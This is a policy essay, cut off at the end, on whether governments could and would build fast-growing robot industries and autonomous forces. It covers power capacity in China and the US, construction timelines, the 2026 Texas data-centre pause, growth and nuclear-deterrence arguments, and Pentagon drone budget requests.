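China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about twice Germany's total, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Of this, 315 GW was solar and 119 GW was wind. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) puts China's total capacity at 3.89 terawatts (TW, thousands of GW), up 16.1% in a year. At that rate, capacity would double in under five years. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double at the start of a fully automated build-up,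 so China came fairly close to that pace with human workers.

However, the growth in capacity overstates the gain in electricity. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar in China therefore produces about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other capacity. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that China's thermal capacity, mostly coal, also grew, by 6% to just over 1,500 GW.

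China's solar growth then slowed sharply. The country added 110.83 GW in the first nine months of 2026, 53.9% less than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026), which links the disruption to changes in the pricing of renewable electricity. China added only another 12.86 GW in October. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) also reports that Jiangsu province will auction price support for 13 terawatt-hours (TWh) of renewable electricity in 2027. WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that by the end of October, total power capacity was growing by 10.9% a year and the average plant had run for 214 fewer hours than by the same point in 2025.

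Solar construction in China slowed within a few months because firms had less incentive to build, not because they had lost the ability. The panel factories are still there, so Beijing could presumably return to the 2025 pace by restoring the incentive.

The United States builds far less than China. It added 53 GW in 2025, its most since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. Batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, made up 15 GW of that. China added about ten times as much on the headline figures, and its lead in new power plants was probably wider. American developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026, made up of 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and only 6.3 GW of gas. They seem to be building much of it. The EIA (2026) counted 8.3 GW of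 new batteries in the first half of the year, with 14 GW more due in the second. UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*, which relays official data third-hand, gives 62.3 GW of renewables and storage for the year to September.

This record is weak evidence of what the country could build in an emergency. Total American power demand grew by only about 1% in the first half of 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's First-Half 2026 Fuel Mix* (2026), and utilities have no reason to double supply when demand grows that slowly.

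Tax policy has also affected when developers build. American developers installed 11.4 GW of solar in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, as they hurried to qualify for tax credits that the Trump administration was phasing out from 4 July. An analyst quoted in PV Tech's *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV in Q2* (2026) expects annual installations to stay flat at roughly 44 GW through 2031 and names permitting as one of the main obstacles. Cancellations are rising but remain a small problem. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) found that developers dropped 4.7% of planned clean capacity and 2.9% of planned fossil capacity in 2025.

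### How long does it take to build?

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Companies can build them much faster than the power lines and chip factories they depend on. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first Colossus data centre in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 0.946 GW by Epoch AI's count. xAI avoided part of the wait for grid power by bringing in its own gas turbines, and it put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi.

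Solar farms are among the quickest power plants to build. A large one usually takes a year or two once the developer has land, permits and a grid connection. Gas plants take somewhat longer, and buyers also have to wait for turbines. Taylor and Reolfi list turbine supply among the main obstacles to new fossil plants, along with doubts about how many data centres will be built. Faster permits would not relieve a turbine shortage, but a government could order manufacturers to supply military projects first.

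Getting permission for a long power line can take far longer than building it. The EIA expected the 3,650 MW SunZia wind project in New Mexico, the largest onshore wind farm in the United States, to start operating in 2026. The developers of the power line that carries its electricity to Arizona applied for federal permission in 2008 and began construction in 2023, expecting it to take about three years. AI labour and robots might shorten construction, but only a change in law or official practice could remove most of the roughly fifteen years that came before it.

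By contrast, at least one nuclear project took longer to build than to license. The American regulator took about four years to license the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, and the builders then needed about ten to finish the first. Rules that applied during construction caused some of that delay, so building work alone does not account for the ten years. Chinese firms commonly build a reactor in five to seven years. A state in a hurry would probably start with solar panels, batteries and whatever gas turbines it could get.

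Chip factories take years to build even where governments want them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. In Japan, where the state paid a large part of the cost, TSMC and its partners took just under three years to get from groundbreaking to volume production. Permits account for only part of that time, since a plant also needs very clean rooms and specialised machines that few firms make.

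Shulman argues that money would not be the obstacle. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in a single year, on top of its normal revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Customers might well pay, because an AI that did the work of a $100-an-hour employee would earn the $30,000 price of an H100 in 300 hours. But however much customers pay, a new plant cannot produce chips until it is built. A state that waited until AI could run robots before it started new chip plants might have the extra electricity one or two years before the extra chips. It could avoid this by starting the plants early, but it would risk wasting the money if the AI did not arrive.

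### What have governments done to speed building?

The US government has mostly tried to speed up permitting. Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and that July he signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres and open federal land to them. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites for AI data centres. It has also used emergency powers to keep ageing coal plants open, beginning with one in Michigan in May 2025, but this only preserves existing capacity.

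These measures have limits. O'Donovan notes in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that Trump's 2025 tax law might reduce the supply of new power, even as he made data centres a national priority. Federal land also does not come with a grid connection. An American president can simplify federal permits, but states and local authorities still have a large say over connections, water and building.

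Chinese planners have more control over where infrastructure is built. Since 2022 a national programme has directed new data centres towards eight hubs, several in inland provinces with cheap land and plenty of wind and sun. But central planning does not guarantee speed, as the fall in solar construction shows.

### Opposition to data centres

Until 2026, Texas looked like one of the most likely regulatory havens in the United States. It had cheap energy, open land and a Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had welcomed the AI industry. But its politicians remembered the winter storm of 2021, when more than 200 people died and millions lost power while some industrial sites kept running. O'Donovan describes a June 2025 state law that lets the grid operator cut power to data centres in an emergency.

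Requests for connections then grew very fast. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2025), which runs the state's main grid, reported in December 2025 that more than 225 GW of large projects were seeking connections. By August 2026 the figure was 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The most power the grid had ever supplied at once was 91 GW, on 22 July, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

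Developers cannot have meant to build every project in the queue. The requests in this one state nearly matched the average electricity use of the entire United States, which was about 480 GW in the first half of 2026. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Speculative requests still delay serious projects, because engineers have to study the requests ahead of them in the queue.

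On 3 August Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a connection. The order barred any data centre project from moving forward until the audit was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Developers had to report their tax breaks, electricity and water use, on-site power, measures to protect neighbours, and owners. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called the order a "striking reversal" by a governor who faced re-election in November.

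The order named no minimum size, but ERCOT applied it with thresholds, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* and Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describe:

- ERCOT halted Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users. Projects of 75 MW or more had to prove their eligibility before it would classify them.
- It stopped letting new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on.
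- It demanded the information on water, subsidies and ownership from every unconnected data centre or mine of 25 MW or more, including those outside Batch Zero.

Data centres already running could keep operating during the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) also suggests that the pause would probably not cover projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or sites that generate all their own power without connecting through ERCOT. A company with enough turbines or solar panels could therefore avoid the pause for a time.

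On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished, so a site that needed an air permit for its own gas turbines could no longer get one.

The environmental pause ended first. Abbott's office told the environmental agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished collecting information, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, despite protests by residents who feared for their water supply and electricity bills. ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December, so the agency's statement that ERCOT had completed its audit, which FOX 7 Austin also reports, was premature. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that the pause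 on grid connections, then nearly four months old, was over.

The audit may help the projects that survive it. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66.4 GW of demand, in its top tier and another 158, with 127.9 GW, in a second. It excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, from Batch Zero. Texas has not rejected the industry, since the top tier alone would draw more power than all the world's data centres combined drew on average in 2025. The commission's staff have proposed a standard contract under which large users pay the full cost of their connection facilities, which might ease some of the anger over bills.

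Abbott nevertheless lost the election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027. She had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers wrote stricter rules, so builders may face a second pause soon after the first. The result is weak evidence of what Texans think about data centres, because voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

The state's legislature also convenes in January, when the utility commission will probably ask for more authority over data centres, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that institutions with fixed schedules fall behind when technology speeds up. Their example is an American vaccine committee that met almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public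 notice. Schedules matter less when an official only wants to stop something. In Texas, ERCOT froze its study the day Abbott gave the order, but builders were still waiting for permission to connect months later.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to a military build-up. Tyler Norris, a fellow at Duke University, told O'Donovan that in a power shortage there would be pressure to cut off data centres first, "unless a data center is providing a critical national security function". A government building a robot force would claim that its data centres served such a function. The pause is therefore better evidence about what can happen to commercial data centres than about whether a state could obstruct a project that Washington considered essential to defence.

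## Why would a government want such a build-up?

Washington would treat a robot factory as essential to defence only if it expected large gains from it or feared what a rival would do with one. The usual argument for a build-up includes both motives. An economy of machines that build more machines would raise incomes far more than ordinary growth policy can, and the state could turn much of the extra output into weapons. A state that abstained would fall behind one that did not, so even a cautious government would join in out of fear.

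Fear makes the argument harder to refute than it looks, because a government may decide to build if it merely suspects that the rest of the argument is true and thinks its rival suspects the same.

### Income

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a country might raise its income a hundredfold by permitting robot industry that others restrict. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years, and a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years. The same rise would take less than seven years if income doubled every year.

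Shulman expects the public to benefit even if people can no longer earn wages. Some states already spend half of national output, and if the economy grew a hundredfold and they kept spending the same share, their budgets would grow a hundredfold too. Voters might also press for growth if they believed a little more would bring cures for diseases killing people they knew.

The money would come slowly at first, though, because Binder's yearly doublings require a country to reinvest everything it makes. He also calculates a slower pace for a country that consumes half of its output, but even that would require Americans to cut their consumption by more than a third until growth made up the loss, unless foreign investors paid for the new factories. A president who faces an election in three years could reasonably prefer 2% growth.

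### From factories to weapons

A robot industry could also make weapons, and Shulman expects the quantities to be overwhelming. Without human operators, military drones could be as small as insects, and a large enough industry could build hundreds or thousands of them for every person on earth. He also points to the advantage of better weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had guided munitions that reliably hit their targets. He puts the casualty ratio at hundreds or even a thousand to one in the coalition's favour.

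But a large economy does not turn into a large arsenal by itself. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. The American plan of December 2025 was to raise military production to 300,000 drones by 2027. Ukraine makes that many in two weeks to a month, although the American economy is well over a hundred times larger. Ferguson, a technology investor, thinks non-nuclear military power will depend on drone factories, AI, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them despite resistance from established firms and officers. He suspects this last ability matters most.

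Ukraine makes so many drones because it is fighting for survival. The United States produced arms slowly before the Second World War, but its fighter output rose sharply during the war. So peacetime production is a poor guide to what a frightened government could do with the same factories.

### What happens to a state that abstains?

Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One doubles its output every year and the other grows by 3% a year.

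| Year | Doubling every year | Growing by 3% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.06 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.09 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.13 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.16 | 27.6 |

After five years, spending 3% of output on its armed forces would give the first country a military budget of 0.96, not far short of the second country's entire economy. If the second country's economy then also started doubling every year, the first country's economy would stay 27.6 times as large for as long as both kept the same pace.

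The example overstates the fast grower's lead because it leaves out the slow start. If the first country's output instead followed the path that Binder calculates for electricity, doubling in four years and again in another two, it would be only about 2.4 times its rival's after five years. That is still a large gap, but the rival would have much more time to notice and copy.

The Industrial Revolution opened a similar gap slowly. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Mali's income per head at about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and a twenty-fifth today. In the table, a gap widens by that much in less than two and a half years. Mali's history also suggests why a government might fear falling behind, since France, another early industrial power, conquered the country in the late nineteenth century.

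### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In the table, the ratio stops rising once both countries double every year. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a stronger possibility, in which the larger economy also grows faster because it has more output to invest in new labour. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, then

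$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting size and $k$ sets how strongly size raises growth. Take two economies of size 1.1 and 1, with $k$ at 0.1 a year. The larger starts by growing at 11% a year and the smaller at 10%. After nine years they have reached 110 and 10, so a lead of a tenth has become a lead of eleven to one. The formula breaks down soon afterwards, when the larger economy becomes infinite, but any growth that keeps accelerating with size widens a lead in the same way. A country could come to dominate the world like this without attacking anyone.

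Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more or less as one economy. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, stopped trading with the rest, a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it. To outgrow such a bloc, the leader needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70%. (A quarter cannot rise eightfold, so Forethought presumably multiplied the ratio of American to foreign output by eight.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

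Leaving the world market would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a determined government might accept the loss.

Copying is a bigger problem for the leader. Countries that are behind can adopt technology that others invented, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model with American training methods. American AI companies would also earn a great deal by directing workers and machines in places such as Germany, so many of the first self-copying robots might be built abroad. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep the technology at home. Forethought does not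 know whether any government would make that effort.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's economic report, describes the American aim as "global supremacy through technology exports". That aim fits poorly with a strategy of outgrowing other countries, because selling AI abroad brings in money and influence but also gives those countries the means to grow. Export controls on advanced chips fit such a strategy better.

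A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would stop once AI systems held all the sensitive knowledge, because spies would have no human employees to recruit. That might protect secrets inside a data centre, but a rival could still learn how a robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

The members of a winning bloc would also have to wonder whether they would be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and that a single country could forbid its regions to break away.

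A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources first. Shulman gives the example of a country whose robot population doubles 12 times in a year, so that it has 4,096 times as many robots as it started with by the time a rival catches up with its technology. Those robots might already occupy the Moon and the asteroids. But monthly doublings are far faster than today's technology allows, so a government planning for the next decade has little reason to act on this example.

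### Would a larger economy defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

Even people who expect enormous leads in technology accept that nuclear weapons are an obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that automated military research could put the United States years or even centuries ahead of its rivals, but treats that lead as decisive only if it can overcome their nuclear forces.

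Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about this question in *Foreign Affairs*, doubt that it could. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend less on wealth than on which side is willing to take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there is much that the United States cannot force Russia to do. To escape that limit, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, block the orders to fire them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and no state can rehearse the attack.

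Economic size matters most for shooting missiles down. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains why defenders have been at a disadvantage. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. A defender whose economy is ten times as large as the attacker's no longer has that disadvantage. If both countries in the table spent the same share of their output, the faster-growing one on interceptors and the other on missiles, the defender could afford one interceptor for each new missile after about three and a half years, and nearly three per missile after five years.

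Three interceptors per warhead might not be enough. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, eight warheads in a thousand would still get through. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that no leader would risk losing even a few cities, so deterrence would hold, while American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The thousands of interceptors per missile that Shulman envisions might be enough on either view, but at these prices even a thousand per missile would require an economy 10,000 times the size of the rival's, which would take nearly 14 years of doubling every year.

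Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware cheaper, and thinks it could cut the cost tenfold by the mid-2030s without any progress in robotics. The accounts he cites for two rocket companies suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration, the work most open to AI, made up between about half and 70% of spending. If those costs vanished and nothing else changed, the hardware would still cost about 30% to 50% as much as before. AI could also do some of the engineering work on the factory floor, but much of the rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from robots and cheaper materials. An industrial explosion would therefore help missile defence more than a fast software takeoff alone.

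Pimpale and Winter-Levy also disagree about whether an attacker could find submarines. Pimpale proposes satellites that use radar to spot a moving submarine's wake and lasers to see up to 200 metres down, with underwater drones to follow whatever they find. Winter-Levy replies that the ocean is vast, noisy and opaque to most sensors, and that navies would use decoys and jamming. The burden of proof is on Pimpale, because the attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment.

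Rivals would also respond. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close gaps they see in their deterrents. Winter-Levy thinks an industrial build-up would give other states longer to react, because they would notice new missile defences but might not notice if AI made a rival's spies much better at reading data the spies already had.

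Nuclear weapons would probably stop even a very large economy from dictating to a nuclear rival during the first five years or so of yearly doublings, but governments would still fear a rival's build-up. A government that saw a rival's interceptors multiply would want more missiles, and more factories to make them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident they could retaliate, so a threat to that confidence could set off a race.

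### Does political will matter more than technology?

Superior technology has often failed to bring political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. For a few years after 1945 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union with them, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. In most wars, the stronger side uses only part of its strength and withdraws when the aim no longer seems worth fighting for.

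Robots would reduce the number of soldiers a government loses in a war. Ferguson writes that Russia loses 35,000 soldiers a month and recruits only about 29,000, and he thinks many other governments would refuse to accept such losses. A government that lost machines instead of soldiers might fight for much longer. This is a good reply to the example of Vietnam, where American deaths did much to turn the public against the war. It works less well for Afghanistan, where American deaths had fallen to no more than about two dozen a year before Washington agreed to leave. The United States had failed to build a government that Afghans would defend, and more drones would not have solved that problem.

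All this should make a government doubt that a robot force would let it rule other countries. It gives much less comfort to a government that fears invasion, because an invader can do terrible damage even if it eventually gives up and leaves.

### Would leaders believe the forecasts in time?

American officials already talk about AI as a race. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes Donald Trump saying "America is going to win it". But most of the forecasts it cites are modest. The full range is from GDP gains of about 1% to 45%, usually over ten years. Goldman Sachs estimates 7%, or about 0.7% a year.

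The last row of the Council of Economic Advisers' table gives the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that the economy would grow by at least 45% *a year* if machines could do every human task. At that rate it would double in under two years and grow 41-fold in ten. The council accepts that such machines would bring explosive growth and calls the subject worth studying, but leaves it out of the analysis. The president's economists therefore know the argument for explosive growth, but their published work gives him no reason to prepare for it.

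Security officials might take the prospect of such a build-up more seriously than politicians. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* predicts that they will see the importance of AGI first, and notes that governments put enormous effort into nuclear weapons while they were still theoretical. The precedent is fair, but the US government feared at the time that Germany would get the bomb first. So a report that China had begun to double its robot factories every year would probably persuade more officials than any model of economic growth.

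Leaders could also be convinced late and still have time to act. If the first doubling of output takes several years, they can see robot numbers climb before the economy as a whole looks unusual. But a late start would set them back more on things that take years to build, such as chip plants.

### Would rulers be afraid of the machines?

A ruler might hesitate to build an army that could escape his control. Shulman agrees that no state would want AI systems to take over, and he told 80,000 Hours that he has reasonable hope that governments would avoid growing as fast as possible. They might settle for doubling the economy every year instead of every month. But a cautious country falls behind if its rivals are less cautious. If one country doubles its output every two years for safety while an equal rival doubles every year, it will have less than a fifth of the rival's output after five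 years. Each side can use the other's speed to justify its own, unless they agree to slow down together.

Job losses might frighten an elected government more than rogue robots would. Shulman answers that the state could support everyone from a much larger economy. But people would lose their jobs before most of the new wealth arrived. His answer also assumes that citizens still have some political influence or that their rulers are generous. A government that no longer depended on its people for taxes or soldiers would have less reason to share the wealth with them.

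Some rulers would see that independence as a benefit. Others would worry that whoever ran the machines could replace them. Both reactions are reasonable, and a ruler might well have both. He would most likely want the robots but insist on tight personal control, which would slow the build-up without preventing it.

### Which governments would want it most?

Democracies have strong reasons to want higher incomes and fewer dead soldiers, but they would find it hard to outgrow their allies. Forethought thinks many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade and making everyone poorer. It is easier to imagine a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, already includes Japan, though it also includes Qatar, which is not a democracy.

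An elected government might also fear its own companies. Forethought calculates that a company with $1 trillion of machinery could overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months if its machinery doubled every month. Forethought thinks this unlikely, but a government that found it even slightly plausible would want to take control of the build-up early.

China's leaders have an economic motive too. The Council of Economic Advisers suggests that growth from AI may be especially important to China because its once-rapid growth has slowed. Forethought's podcast on the physical economy raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. Ferguson thinks China is the most obvious winner from AI and drones because it dominates drone manufacturing and has fewer old military institutions to protect. However, it has not fought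 a war since 1979 and lacks combat data. Russia is running short of soldiers and may have an even stronger motive, but he thinks it has little technology left to act on that motive.

Small rich states would mainly want the money. Shulman expects the United Arab Emirates to permit robot industry if it could multiply the country's income a hundredfold. The country's economy is now worth about half a trillion dollars, so that rise would make it larger than today's American economy. Its neighbours and the great powers would probably intervene. One LessWrong commenter thinks a small country with a head start could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacks it or cuts off its trade. A small state would therefore need a powerful protector, which would probably demand a share of the output and a say in what the robots made.

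Individual leaders may want things that their countries do not. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup would be more likely than an ordinary American government to try to outgrow the world, because it could use obedient AI systems to run the state and block exports that private firms would want to make. Other people would bear most of the loss in trade and consumption. Such rulers could also wait longer for the returns. A president who leaves office in three years would see almost none of a hundredfold rise in output, while a dictator who expected to rule for another twenty might see all of it.

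## What autonomous forces are governments building now?

In 2026 the United States, Ukraine, Russia and China were all buying uncrewed weapons. Governments' motives are hard to observe, but some of these purchases are public. Their conduct shows how badly they want these weapons, what they will pay, and whether anyone at home stops them. It can't show what they would do with AI that could run a factory without people, because none of them had such AI.

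An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Few of the machines in this section do that. Officials often call any uncrewed machine "autonomous", which is misleading because some, such as drones that a pilot steers by video, are remote-controlled.

### The American programmes

The first large American attempt, Replicator, fell short. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years to counter China's larger forces. By the end of that period, it had delivered only hundreds, according to press reports. Some models were reportedly unreliable or slow to make, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control drones from different companies. The problems were mostly in engineering and production, and politics had little to do with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's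 *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* describes a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, as Replicator's apparent successor. The Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to Trimble in *Debrief*.

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that its Drone Dominance programme would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Military Times reports that the Army expected tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the best performers win orders. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the start-up Vector earned an award to build 5,000 drones by coming fourth in the long-range part of the second trial.

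In April 2026 the administration asked for far more money under the same name. Its request for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026, had two parts. One was $1.1 trillion in ordinary defence funds, which Congress votes on every year. The other was $350 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. The second part included $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance":

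- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, and to assure manufacturers of future demand
- $14.4 billion for defence against enemy drones, with protection for more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for a supply network that could keep the machines running under attack
- $4.5 billion for software that lets different machines work together, the problem that had troubled Replicator
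- $4.3 billion for operators, exercises and maintenance

Less than a third of the money, $16.9 billion, would buy robots. That would pay for nearly six million small drones at $2,900 each, but the actual number of robots would be much lower because the money would also buy boats and submarines, which cost far more.

### One request or two?

In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army that he wanted roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. He said the Pentagon would go from thousands of autonomous weapons to hundreds of thousands and then millions. Military Times reported that this money was separate from the $53.6 billion, and ExecutiveGov reported that it was outside the fiscal 2027 request. If they were right, the Pentagon was seeking over $100 billion in total.

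Hegseth did not name a budget line, but he was almost certainly giving a round figure for the $53.6 billion drone request. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (as the Department of Defense is now also known), itemises the whole $350 billion, including the $53.6 billion. The only other technology item of similar size is $46 billion for AI computing. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* also places the drone money inside the reconciliation package.

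The overview lists all $53.6 billion in one budget line, which would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The administration asked for another $1.0 billion for the Group in ordinary funds, for a total of $54.6 billion. That $1.0 billion seems to be separate from the $1 billion small-drone purchase, which was under way before Congress could vote on the 2027 budget.

Fox News describes the request as a surge from about $225 million to about $55 billion, a roughly 240-fold rise. The comparison exaggerates the growth in American drone spending because the Group was only a few months old, other offices had been buying drones for years, and, as Fox News notes, the new money covers programmes across several services.

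The rest of the package is also evidence of what the administration wants. It has $48.7 billion for critical minerals, including the rare earths needed for robot motors, and the $46 billion for government-owned computing. Together with the drones, this comes close to a published plan for a robot force and its main inputs. But $53.6 billion is only about 0.16% of GDP, a tiny fraction of what Binder's yearly doublings would require. This share is based on the Senate Appropriations Committee's estimate that its own $1.07 trillion defence bill equals 3.22% of GDP.

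### What did Congress do?

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the fiscal 2027 money. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that by September the full House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee had each backed the $1.0 billion in ordinary funds. Their bills left out the $53.6 billion, which depended on reconciliation. The Senate Armed Services bill would also limit the Group's funds and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

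Reconciliation made little progress. In June two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, doubted that the Senate would pass such a bill, and Donald Trump publicly rebuked McConnell. In July the House narrowly approved a first step towards $60 billion for needs arising from the war with Iran, and put off the larger request. The Senate had not taken that step by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By then Democrats had won control of both chambers, starting in January.

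Republicans could still have passed the package before they handed over power, and Trump urged them to. Political Wire's *Republicans Lose Hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026) reports that House Republicans told Axios it had no chance of passing without spending cuts, and that many did not want to spend their last 16 days in session adding to the national debt. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* that a version with around $100 billion for defence might do better.

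In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in *Defense, 2027*, including an additional $3 billion for the Group. If that comes on top of the $1.0 billion already requested, the Group would get about 7% of what the administration wanted. Working within a fixed total, the senators gave far more to munitions, $47.2 billion.

Few of the objections concerned robots. House appropriators called the use of reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk, because they thought recurring purchases belonged in the annual budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that drone technology and other priorities need steady funding increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would achieve none of these priorities. Democrats objected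 to the overall size of the defence budget and to the war with Iran. The failure is therefore not evidence of a refusal to build robot forces, though debt, procedure or an unrelated war can stall a build-up as easily as fear of the machines can.

War did not bring the money either. American forces fought Iran in 2026, and the White House asked for $67 billion to cover the costs, but Congress had not approved it by mid-November. A distant and disputed war seems to have made agreement harder. An attack on American territory would probably have a very different effect.

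Reconciliation sometimes succeeds, as in 2025, when Congress used it to give national defence about $152 billion. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that the department could also sacrifice some expensive traditional weapons to pay for drones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). But large transfers between programmes normally need the consent of congressional committees, whose members often represent the places that build those weapons.

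In the meantime a stopgap law funded the government until 11 December. Such laws usually hold each programme at the previous year's rate, so the Group presumably still had about $225 million a year to spend. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators were discussing another stopgap, into late March. Congress agreed more easily on energy than on drones that month. The same article reports that on 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 to pass a Senate-approved bill to speed up permits for power plants, power lines and data centres.

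### What has the Pentagon received?

The Pentagon has received thousands of machines, most of them for defence. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* reports that deliveries in 2026 to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, included more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones. The Army separately delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones launched from aircraft or vehicles, to 11 divisions and three task forces, according to *Defense Watch*.

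| Money or machines | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
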